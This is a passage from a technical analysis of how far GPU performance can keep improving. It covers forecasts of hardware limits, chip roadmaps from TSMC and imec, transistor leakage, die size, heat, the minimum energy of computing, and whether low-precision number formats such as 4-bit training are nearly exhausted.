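The forecast's biggest limitation is that it leaves out tensor cores. The H100, released the same year as the forecast, already reaches almost exactly the top of the range on its 16-bit tensor cores, and Rubin is four times as fast. Even for multiplying FP32 matrices, Lockwood lists Rubin at 400 teraFLOP/s, three times its speed on ordinary circuits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu clearly stated that they excluded tensor cores, so this isn't an error in their forecast, but a reader who took it as a limit on AI computing would have been wrong from the start.

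The researchers knew that node names are not measurements, but used them because they closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors. The names work in the speed formula as long as their relationship with speed stays the same. But they are not good enough for setting the floor, because a manufacturer can give a process any name, including one that implies a part thinner than an atom.

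Chipmakers expect the node names to go below the model's floor. Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the main chipmakers, has a roadmap that reaches "0.3 nm" by 2038, according to Tom's Hardware. Lowering the floor to 0.3 nm would move the first kink in the worked example from 2030 to about 2041. However, imec also expects the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, which, unlike the names, is a physical length, to stop shrinking in 2030. The model's median date for the first kink could therefore be about right for that distance, though partly by luck.

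The names also seem to overstate past progress. If process size halves every 4.76 years, a transistor's area should halve every 2.38 years. (The researchers give 3.23 years, which doesn't follow from their trend.) Yet the number of transistors per GPU doubled only every 2.68 years, even though dies were getting larger.

The model counts all the cores in a package and has no separate term for the number or size of the dies. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argued that larger GPUs wouldn't change the result much, because by Pollack's rule a tenfold increase in area would raise performance only about threefold. But Pollack's rule describes the effect of making a single core more complex. A GPU with ten times the area can instead have ten times as many cores, and the researchers' formula then gives an 8.3-fold gain.

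The forecast's argument about cost is better. A GPU with twice as much silicon costs more to make, so larger packages may raise speed without improving price-performance.

The forecast also leaves out 3D stacking, which puts several layers of transistors in one chip. In its model, stacking would have the same effect as adding dies. Each doubling of the transistors in a package would double the cap on cores, which would raise the plateau 1.9-fold and delay it by 2.7 years. A package with four times as many transistors would level off at 3.6 times the speed, more than five years later. The forecast is therefore much more convincing for a single flat die than for a package.

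The model has no explicit limit on heat, which probably makes the forecast too optimistic, although some of the size estimates behind the floor take heat into account. At their maximum power ratings, the H100 delivers 0.096 teraFLOP/s of FP32 per watt and Rubin 0.057. At Rubin's efficiency, a GPU at the worked example's plateau of 6.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would draw about 11 kilowatts, nearly five times as much as Rubin. The true figure might be lower, because the power ratings also allow for heavy work on the tensor cores.

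So far, better cooling has let NVIDIA keep raising its GPUs' power consumption. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, the liquid-cooled rack NVIDIA uses for Blackwell could handle 1.8-kilowatt GPUs with minor changes.

### Other forecasts of the limit

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared their result with four other forecasts, which covered different things. Two were more optimistic about hardware in general, and a third was not really about single chips.

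Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on AI hardware, argued in 2021 that manufacturers could probably still increase transistor density 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well 3D stacking worked. GPUs then had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and the 20-fold figure came from the billion that the industry roadmap implied for 2028. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has roughly 200 million, so density has risen about fourfold. A forecast on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, is for 757 million in logic circuits by 2034. If that is right, the 20-fold gain will arrive at least six years later than the roadmap implied.

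In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of the 2021 predictions, Veedrac conceded that the evidence favoured the view that Moore's law was running into trouble. But AI chips had improved so quickly by other means that Veedrac could no longer tell how much transistor density had contributed.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast that the amount of computing a dollar buys would grow about a millionfold from 2020 before levelling off, according to Epoch AI's summary. The estimate allowed for more specialised chips and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expect GPUs to level off at only about 3 to 30 times the speed of the best gaming card of 2020, which implies a far lower ceiling on computing per dollar if prices stay constant.

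The forecast's price-performance figure hides this gap. It puts the plateau at 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years, but that is roughly the total number of operations one such GPU would perform in that time. The calculation seems to omit the division by price. At $10,000 per GPU, the correct figure would be about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

The forecast also cited Intel as projecting that chips would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by about 2030, which would match the top of the forecast's range. The source is *Moore's Law* by Ann Kelleher, who led technology development at Intel. But Kelleher projected that by the end of the decade everyone would have, on average, a petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) of computing less than a millisecond away. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the computing could be in a data centre and spread over many chips.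 Kelleher's article is therefore not evidence for a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU.

Kelleher did predict that Intel would fit about a trillion transistors into a single device by 2030. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion. If transistors per package keep growing at the rate they did from the H100 to Rubin, NVIDIA will pass a trillion around 2030.

The remaining forecast, from the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), is that the main dimensions on a chip will stop shrinking around 2028. Engineers across the chip industry use the roadmap to plan ahead. Constantin's date of 2029 for the limit of lithography came from the roadmap's chair, Paolo Gargini, so it adds little independent support for the 2028 forecast.

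The roadmap had been wrong before. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an earlier IRDS paper that predicted traditional scaling would end by about 2024. The IRDS paper also predicted that a transistor's channel, the part that current flows through, would stop shrinking at about 12 nm, far above the model's lower limit.

IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* has been updated through 2025. According to Veedrac's review, the roadmap has delayed its target for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm following a year later. The roadmap attributes the delay partly to other ways of saving space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Veedrac was unsure whether this meant that shrinking had stalled or that engineers had found easier improvements. The new dates imply that wires will shrink more slowly than the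 2022 forecast assumed, but for longer.

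## Physical limits on one chip: transistor density, area, power and heat

A single die faces four physical limits: how densely manufacturers can pack transistors, how large a die they can print, how much heat they can remove, and how little energy an operation can use. NVIDIA's largest dies have been close to the size limit since 2017. Each full process generation now increases logic density by only 20 to 25 per cent. Heat per square centimetre has risen by about half since the H100, though liquid cooling can in principle remove several times more. The minimum energy per operation is probably around a hundredth of what GPUs use today.

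### Why small transistors leak

A transistor is a channel of silicon between two contacts, with a gate beside it. The voltage on the gate raises or lowers an energy barrier in the channel. When the barrier is low, current flows and the transistor is on. When the barrier is high, the transistor should be off, but some electrons still get across.

Some electrons go over the barrier. Heat gives them a spread of energies, and the number with enough energy to cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold, however small the transistor is. Experimental IBM transistors need about 70 millivolts, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026).

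Other electrons go through the barrier by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The probability falls exponentially with the barrier's thickness, so tunnelling matters only across a few nanometres. Electrons can tunnel through the thin insulator next to the gate or, if the gate is very short, along the channel.

Estimates of the shortest workable gate vary widely. The thermal-noise limit that Constantin cites is 4 to 5 nm for silicon. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected estimates from 0.5 to 3 nm. (CMOS is the standard type of chip circuit, which pairs two kinds of transistor.)

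Leakage has so far been less of a problem than engineers feared. It rose from about 0.01 per cent of switching power in chips with 1,000 nm features to about 10 per cent at 100 nm, and forecasters in the early 2000s expected it to exceed switching power. Then manufacturers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would leak about 520 watts if they were the older type and about 0.01 watts if they were low-leakage FinFETs. GPU designers probably use faster transistors that leak more, but the improvement was still very large.

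### What the next processes add

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's GPUs, publishes the gains it expects from each process. The table combines figures from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* with those TSMC (2026) announced in April. Designers can take the gain in speed or the saving in power, but not both in full.

| Process | Compared with | Production | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
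|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | N3E | 2026 | +18% | −36% | 1.2× logic, 1.15× whole chip |
| A16 | N2P | 2026–27 | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.10× whole chip |
| N2U | N2P | 2028 | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03× logic |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× logic |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | not stated | not stated | 6% less area |

N3E is one of TSMC's 3 nm processes, and N2P is a faster version of its 2 nm process, N2, with the same design rules. "A14" stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm. Logic density should rise about 1.5-fold from N3E to A13 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.06). TSMC began making N3E chips in volume in 2024, so at this pace density doubles about every eight years. By comparison, TSMC's 7 nm process had three times the logic density of its 16 nm process.

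NVIDIA is unlikely to repeat Rubin's 1.6-fold gain in transistors per die soon, because TSMC promises only 1.15 times the density for a whole chip with its next manufacturing process.

The power savings also depend on the chip's operating voltage. In measurements reported by Semiconductor Digest, N2 used 35 per cent less power than N3E at higher voltages but 24 per cent less at lower ones.

Longer-term plans look similar. Imec's roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, gives the gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring gates) and the height of a standard cell (a small block of transistors that designers use to build circuits). Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the area that logic takes up.

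| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Footprint relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 0.65 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

Transistor density rises 3.2-fold by 2038, again doubling roughly every eight years. After 2030 nearly all of the gain comes from shorter cells, and chipmakers will probably have to stack transistors to achieve it.

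### Three changes to the transistor

**Gate-all-around transistors** replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets. The gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, which gives it firmer control of the channel. TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* explains that FinFETs needed a replacement because their gates could not get any shorter without losing that control, and designers had already cut some transistors to a single fin. Designers can also make the sheets any width, whereas a FinFET must have a whole number of fins. TSMC introduced gate-all-around transistors with N2, and imec expects them to remain in use until A10.

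**Backside power** moves the wires that supply power to the underside of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on top and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. A16 is essentially N2P with this change, so its row in the table shows roughly what backside power adds. The first version of A14 will not have backside power because it is complex to manufacture and has unresolved heat problems, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Details Cutting-Edge 1.4nm Chip Node With Big Speed And Efficiency Gains*. A12, a version of A14 with backside power, is due in 2029. A16 has slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

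**Stacked transistors** save area by putting the two kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit on top of each other. TechInsights' *CFETs Stack Transistors Vertically* estimates that this could increase density by 50 per cent, while IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* reports nearly twice the density of IBM's 2 nm technology. IBM also projects 70 per cent lower energy use and a 50 per cent speedup, but it still has to improve how heat escapes from the stack.

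Samsung and Intel have built stacked transistors at gate pitches of 42 and 45 nm, which is already about the spacing imec's roadmap calls for. Manufacturing them reliably is much further behind. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that an improved way of wiring the lower transistors from below raised the share that survived manufacturing from 45 to 85 per cent. A GPU with hundreds of billions of transistors needs almost all of them to work. Imec expects chipmakers to adopt stacking from the A7 node onwards, which would mean 2033 at the earliest.

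### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Much of a processor's area is SRAM, fast memory that usually takes six transistors per bit. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's densest SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in the 3 nm process N3E, the same as in the earlier 5 nm process. Another 3 nm process shrank the cell by only 5 per cent.

The 2 nm SRAM cell is still 0.021 square micrometres, according to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025). But TSMC increased memory density by about 10 per cent, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, by shrinking the circuits around the cells. It could do this because gate-all-around transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, which allowed TSMC to connect 512 cells to each shared wire instead of 256.

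There is little left to gain this way. A square millimetre filled with only cells of that size would hold 47.6 megabits, and TSMC's design already reaches 80 per cent of that.

WikiChip Fuse calculated how much area SRAM would take up on a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM. The share would be 18 per cent on TSMC's 16 nm process and nearly 30 per cent on 3 nm, where the chip would measure 44 mm². If logic shrinks as TSMC promises for N2 and A14, and SRAM gains only the 10 per cent already achieved, those two full generations would reduce the chip's area by only a quarter, to about 33 mm², and SRAM would take up a third of it.

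Stacking may help here too. IBM projects 40 per cent more on-chip memory from its stacked design.

### The reticle limit

Designers cannot make dies much larger to compensate for slow growth in density, because lithography limits die size. A lithography machine shines light onto a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and projects a reduced image onto the silicon. This image, called the field, can be at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², which is known as the reticle limit. The H100's 814 mm² die fills 95 per cent of it. NVIDIA's V100 was already 815 mm² in 2017, so die area has contributed nothing to growth since then, and NVIDIA has added a second die instead.

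The newest lithography machines make the problem worse. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced machines, has raised their numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, from 0.33 to 0.55. The size of the smallest detail a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the NA, so these "high-NA" machines can print details about 1.7 times smaller, down to 8 nm.

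A wider cone of light also hits the mask at more slanted angles, so the mask's raised pattern casts shadows. *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond* (2017) found that the optics would have to reduce the image eightfold instead of fourfold to avoid this. With standard-size masks, that would cut the field to a quarter of its area. The designers therefore doubled the reduction in one direction only, which gives a field of 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². SPIE's *Improving the resolution of extreme-UV lithography scanners* adds that this keeps output above 150 wafers an hour, whereas a quarter-size field would have held it below 100.

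The H100's die is almost twice as large as the area a High-NA EUV machine can print in one exposure. Chipmakers could print such a die in two exposures and stitch the halves together, but they would have to align the halves very precisely. Larger masks would avoid stitching. ASML's chief executive calls them "a no-brainer" in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024). ASML now plans a pilot in 2031 and volume production from 2033, for dies of up to about 800 mm², according to *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* (Braun).

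GPU makers can probably avoid the smaller field until then, because TSMC doesn't plan to use high-NA machines for A14. Stacked transistors may make it harder to avoid, because they need fine wires. IBM says chipmakers could in theory print these wires with older machines, but only through many repeated steps that tend to introduce errors.

### Why power per area rose

The formula behind Dennard scaling covers only the power that transistors use to switch. A fuller version adds leakage:

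P ≈ αCV²f + VI

C, V and f now stand for the capacitance, voltage and clock rate of the whole chip; α is the share of the circuits that switch on each clock tick, and I is the total leakage current.

Shrinking every transistor dimension 1.4-fold lets twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The effect on switching power depends on how the voltage changes.

| Change | Power per transistor | Power per area |
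|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls 1.4-fold, clock rises 1.4-fold | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Voltage stays the same, clock rises 1.4-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Voltage and clock both stay the same | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The top row shows Dennard scaling, which ended because of leakage. To run at a lower supply voltage without slowing down, a transistor has to turn on at a lower gate voltage, but it then leaks more current when it is off. If each 70-millivolt change in gate voltage changes that current tenfold, lowering the turn-on voltage by 0.1 volts raises leakage about 27-fold.

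Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite one estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that voltage would fall only to 0.6 volts, which would cut switching power by about a quarter.

Wires are another reason power per area has risen. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and chips now contain kilometres of them. A 2004 study that Ho and colleagues cite found that wires already accounted for about half of switching power. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, roughly four times the energy of a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

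### Heat per square centimetre

At full power, the H100 produces 700 watts of heat from 8.14 cm² of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Rubin produces up to 2,300 watts from two dies. If each die fills the whole 8.58 cm² exposure field, that is 134 watts per square centimetre, 1.6 times the H100's figure. At Rubin's more efficient 1,800-watt setting, it produces 105 watts per square centimetre. These figures slightly overestimate the heat from the silicon in both GPUs, because memory and other parts of the package use some of the power.

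The increase came from more transistors and a faster clock. Each Rubin die has 2.1 times as many transistors as the H100 die and runs at 1.3 times the clock speed. If each transistor had used as much energy per clock cycle as before, power per die would have risen 2.7-fold. It rose 1.6-fold, so energy per transistor per cycle fell by about 40 per cent.

Liquid cooling can remove much more heat than this. In *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (1981), David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease cut narrow water channels into a piece of silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre, with the silicon 71°C hotter than the incoming water. If the water enters at 45°C and the chip can reach 100°C, the same design would remove about 610 watts per square centimetre, more than four times what Rubin produces over the same area. GPU makers usually press a water-cooled metal plate onto the package instead,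 which is less effective because of the layers between the silicon and the water.

The average also hides hot spots, since tensor cores under heavy load produce more heat than the circuits around them. Intel placed temperature sensors less than a quarter of a millimetre apart in a stacked AI chip and slowed only the cores that were too hot. This reduced delays by 24 per cent, according to the VLSI Symposium summary.

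Future packages will use more power mainly because they will contain more dies. In March 2025, Huang said that NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack would draw 600 kilowatts. The rack was to hold 144 packages of four dies each, so each package would draw at most 4.2 kilowatts, or just over one kilowatt per die, about the same as a Rubin die. NVIDIA has since changed its plans for the rack. TSMC plans packages with about ten large compute dies for 2028. At Rubin's power per die, such a package would draw 11 or 12 kilowatts.

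### Whether heat or density holds GPUs back

Hardware forecasters disagree about whether more transistors would help a GPU that is already close to its power limit. Some argue that they would not, because if density doubles but each transistor uses as much energy as before, the chip has to leave more of its transistors switched off ("dark silicon"). On this view, NVIDIA divides its dies among specialised circuits because the chip can't power all of them at once.

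Others reply that GPUs run well above their most efficient speed. NVIDIA sells the same dies in laptops at much lower power, and halving a desktop GPU's power reduces its performance by much less than half. A designer with more transistors could therefore run all of them a little slower. They add that specialised circuits save energy and area whether or not power limits the chip.

Adding transistors can increase a chip's output without using more power, but only until the voltage can fall no further. If the clock rate is proportional to the voltage, power per transistor rises with the cube of the clock rate. Twice as many transistors on the same power budget would then run at 79 per cent of the speed and do 1.6 times as much work, but the voltage would have to fall from 0.7 to 0.56 volts. At 0.5 volts, the chip would have 2.7 times as many transistors and do about twice as much work, and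 designers could not lower the voltage further to make use of more. Imec's roadmap doesn't reach a 2.7-fold gain in density until after 2035, so extra density should remain useful for about another decade, even if transistors become no more efficient.

People who stress power as a limit were right that manufacturing would provide only part of the efficiency gain. Around the start of 2022, one of them gave 65 per cent odds that operations per joule would rise about tenfold by 2028, roughly twofold from manufacturing and fivefold from better low-precision circuits. NVIDIA's A100, the top data-centre GPU at the time, delivered 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 400 watts. Rubin delivers 2.2 times as much per watt at 16 bits, and about 20 times as much if its 4-bit speed is compared with the A100's 16-bit speed.

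The price of electricity isn't yet a serious constraint. Ho and colleagues estimated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

### The minimum energy of computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. To see why, imagine storing a bit as a single gas molecule in a box of volume V₀, on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left, wherever it started. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and V is the volume it can move in, so the work needed is

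W = ∫ (kT/V) dV from V₀/2 to V₀ = kT ln 2

If the temperature stays constant, the molecule gains no energy and all of this work leaves as heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, it comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value of kT without the ln 2.)

The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because each operation involves many bits and each transistor has to be reliable. The chance that heat flips a transistor is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of its energy barrier. With a barrier at the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, the result would be wrong half the time. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip has about 5 × 10²⁶ switching events a year. Limiting the expected number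 of errors to one a year would require a barrier of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, almost 90 times the Landauer limit.

Ho and colleagues estimated how far conventional chips could improve in practice. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

E = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy per switch, c is the capacitance of a wire per unit length, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. They considered 4-bit arithmetic because it needs the least energy.

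| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The upper figure allows for control circuits and other overheads.

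With the middle value of each range (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, and the chip performs about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Their result is lower because when either term is unusually large in a draw, it makes up most of the total energy.

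To compare this with the H100, they divided it by 16, assuming that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits. The resulting limit is 207 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency. Their standard deviation is a factor of five, so the plausible range is about 40 to 1,000 times. For 4-bit arithmetic, no conversion is needed, and the limit is about 310 times Rubin's efficiency.

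The estimate covers only conventional digital chips, so it excludes optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, carbon nanotubes, and reversible circuits, which recover energy instead of releasing it all as heat. Some of these could exceed the limit. A TSMC test chip that computes inside its memory reached 234 trillion operations per joule at 0.5 volts, about 15 times Rubin's 4-bit figure. However, a small test circuit avoids most of the overheads of a complete GPU.

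I think 207-fold is too optimistic for conventional GPUs, for three reasons.

- **Voltage.** Ho and colleagues treat leakage as negligible even at 0.1 volts. But at 60 millivolts per tenfold change, a 0.1-volt transistor passes at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. If it leaked as little as they assume, it would also switch extremely slowly. They acknowledge that leakage needs more careful treatment at low voltages. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 in the middle case would cut the remaining improvement to about 80-fold.
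- **Wires.** The industry's 2022 roadmap expected no fall in wire capacitance for 15 years, and only a modest fall in gate pitch and voltage by 2037. Together these would cut the energy used by wires about 1.7-fold. Most of the 207-fold gain therefore depends on improvements that the industry has not planned.
- **Memory.** The wire lengths cover only the arithmetic circuits and leave out the energy of moving data to and from memory.

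Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit arithmetic doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, even an 80-fold gain would take until around 2040, and a 207-fold gain would take a few years longer. Efficiency at 16 bits has recently improved much more slowly.

### Which limit binds first

Since 2017, area has been the first physical limit a GPU chip reaches. A chip can't get much bigger, so its transistor count can rise only as fast as transistor density, which TSMC and imec expect to double about every eight years.

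Heat should be a looser constraint than density for the rest of this decade. TSMC's figures imply that from N3E to A14 logic density will rise about 1.4-fold, while power at the same speed will fall by about half. A full-size die on A14 would produce about 30 per cent less heat than one on N3E at the same clock rate. NVIDIA will probably use some of that margin for faster clocks or busier circuits, as it did with Rubin.

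If chipmakers start to stack transistors around 2033, heat could become a tighter limit than die area. Stacking packs more circuits into each square centimetre and makes it harder for heat to escape, so a die might be unable to run all the transistors it has room for at full speed.

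## Number formats and memory: the case that the large gains are used up

NVIDIA's GPUs have gained at least as much speed from shorter number formats and from circuits that only multiply matrices as from denser transistors. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that such gains are nearly used up. Evidence from 2026 mostly supports him on number formats, because models lose accuracy quickly below 4 bits. His argument about memory is also sound, although memory has improved faster than he implied. But better software has since doubled or tripled the output of some existing GPUs.

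### Dettmers's argument

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that quickly run out: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, the tensor memory accelerator (TMA, a circuit that copies blocks of data in the background), 8-bit arithmetic and then 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers's earlier research had found that 4 bits per number gave models the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. Any further change of format should therefore either save memory but slow arithmetic, or speed up arithmetic but use more memory. In December 2025 Dettmers concluded that "we have essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements".

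The other half of the argument is that smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than they improve the movement of data to the arithmetic units. Large on-chip memories are slower than small ones, even with the same technology, because the data has further to travel. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s on one chip, about 300 times Rubin's 4-bit peak, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough. Dettmers also expects gains from better racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

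### The 2018 date

Half the features on Dettmers's list are older than 2018. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs gained fast 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. The 2018 date fits gaming cards better, since they first got tensor cores that year.

NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 already had all three, so it makes a useful baseline. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per package rose about 32-fold, and none of that came from a shorter format. Performance per dollar would have stayed flat only if a Rubin package cost 32 times as much as a V100. In the MIT data, the price of the fastest GPUs doubled every 3.4 years, or about sixfold over nine years. At that rate, performance per dollar would have risen about fivefold, or about 20 per cent a year.

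So performance per dollar did not peak in 2018, but Dettmers has a point that much of the growth since then came from new number formats. Epoch AI's recent estimate of 49 per cent a year includes purchases of chips with new formats, and growth at a fixed format looks less than half as fast. If tensor cores are excluded, 2018 is nearly right as the date of the peak. FP32 speed on ordinary circuits rose from 15.7 teraFLOP/s on the V100 to 130 on Rubin, but at the same assumed prices that is only about 1.3 times as much per dollar. This small gain mainly reflects NVIDIA's design choices.

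The listed features also kept improving after NVIDIA added them. HBM bandwidth rose from 0.9 terabytes per second on the V100 to 19.2 on Rubin. Over the same period, tensor cores became about 16 times as fast per die at 16 bits.

Rubin has already provided one test of the claim about the last significant generation. It has 3.5 times Blackwell's 4-bit speed, 1.6 times its 16-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, without a shorter number format. These gains are significant by any ordinary standard. Later generations will have less room to improve, though, if density doubles only every eight years.

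### Why a shorter number saves so much silicon

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. It multiplies the significands much as people do long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding the results. Two significands of *p* bits need *p*² one-bit products, so halving *p* cuts this part of the circuit to a quarter of its size.

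| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | One-bit products | Rubin's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 121 | 4 petaFLOP/s |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 4 petaFLOP/s |
| FP8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 17.5 petaFLOP/s |
| FP4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 35 petaFLOP/s |

The significand column includes an implied leading 1 that is not stored. Most AI developers use the 16-bit format BF16 for training because its longer exponent covers a wider range of values. The FP8 row describes the more precise of two common versions.

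Rubin's peak speed rises more slowly than the multipliers shrink. From BF16 to FP4, the number of one-bit products per multiplication falls 16-fold, but peak speed rises only 8.75-fold. Tensor cores add the products in 32-bit form whatever the input format, so the adders don't shrink with the multipliers. The input wires also carry only twice as many numbers when each number is half as long.

Multiplier circuits are now so small that there is little left to remove. An FP4 number can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. A model's numbers span a much wider range, so the hardware divides them into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale factor is 2, and the block can represent 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, with either sign. A value of 0.4 in that block rounds to zero.

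Manufacturers have improved 4-bit formats mainly by improving the scales. MXFP4, an industry standard, has one scale for every 32 numbers and allows only powers of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16 and stores it as an 8-bit fraction, which raises the storage needed to 4.5 bits per number. Rubin adds a scale with a wider range, which removes the need for a second scale covering the whole matrix. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the new scale gave almost exactly the same rounding error as NVFP4. The new scale simplifies the arithmetic but doesn't shorten the numbers, which is the kind of refinement Dettmers predicted.

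### Training in 4 bits

Rounding is a bigger problem when training a model than when using it, because training changes each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) by small amounts that coarse rounding can distort. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares a model with 12 billion weights, trained mostly in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, stayed within 1 per cent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for the 8-bit model. It averaged 56.7 on coding tests against 59.5, a difference the researchers suspect was noise.

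They needed several techniques to do this. They rounded gradients (the values the optimiser uses to change the weights) up or down at random, so that 2.3 becomes 2 seven times in ten and 3 the other three, and the errors average out over many steps. They mixed the values within a block before rounding, so that a single very large one doesn't make the rest round to zero. They also kept 16 per cent of the model's main layers in 16 bits, because training failed when every layer used 4.

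That last requirement has been hard to remove. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several research groups, but a model with 8 billion weights still became unstable after 300 billion tokens when all its layers used 4 bits. With the last 15 per cent of layers in 16 bits, it finished training on a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 per cent above that of a 16-bit model. They also found that weaker methods often looked better for the first 150 billion tokens, so short experiments that seem to show training working at 3 bits or fewer deserve some suspicion.

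The largest public test of 4-bit training is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights that uses 55 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in 4 bits, again keeping the last 15 per cent of layers and some other parts in higher precision. Training a second copy entirely in 16 bits would have cost too much, so the researchers branched off from the 4-bit run at three points and trained each branch in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. Two branches ended with a loss about a third of a per cent lower than the 4-bit model's. The third showed almost no gap, but it is poor evidence because it began when training was becoming unstable in both formats. The comparison may also understate how much 4-bit training raises the loss, since the branches were short and started from weights trained in 4 bits.

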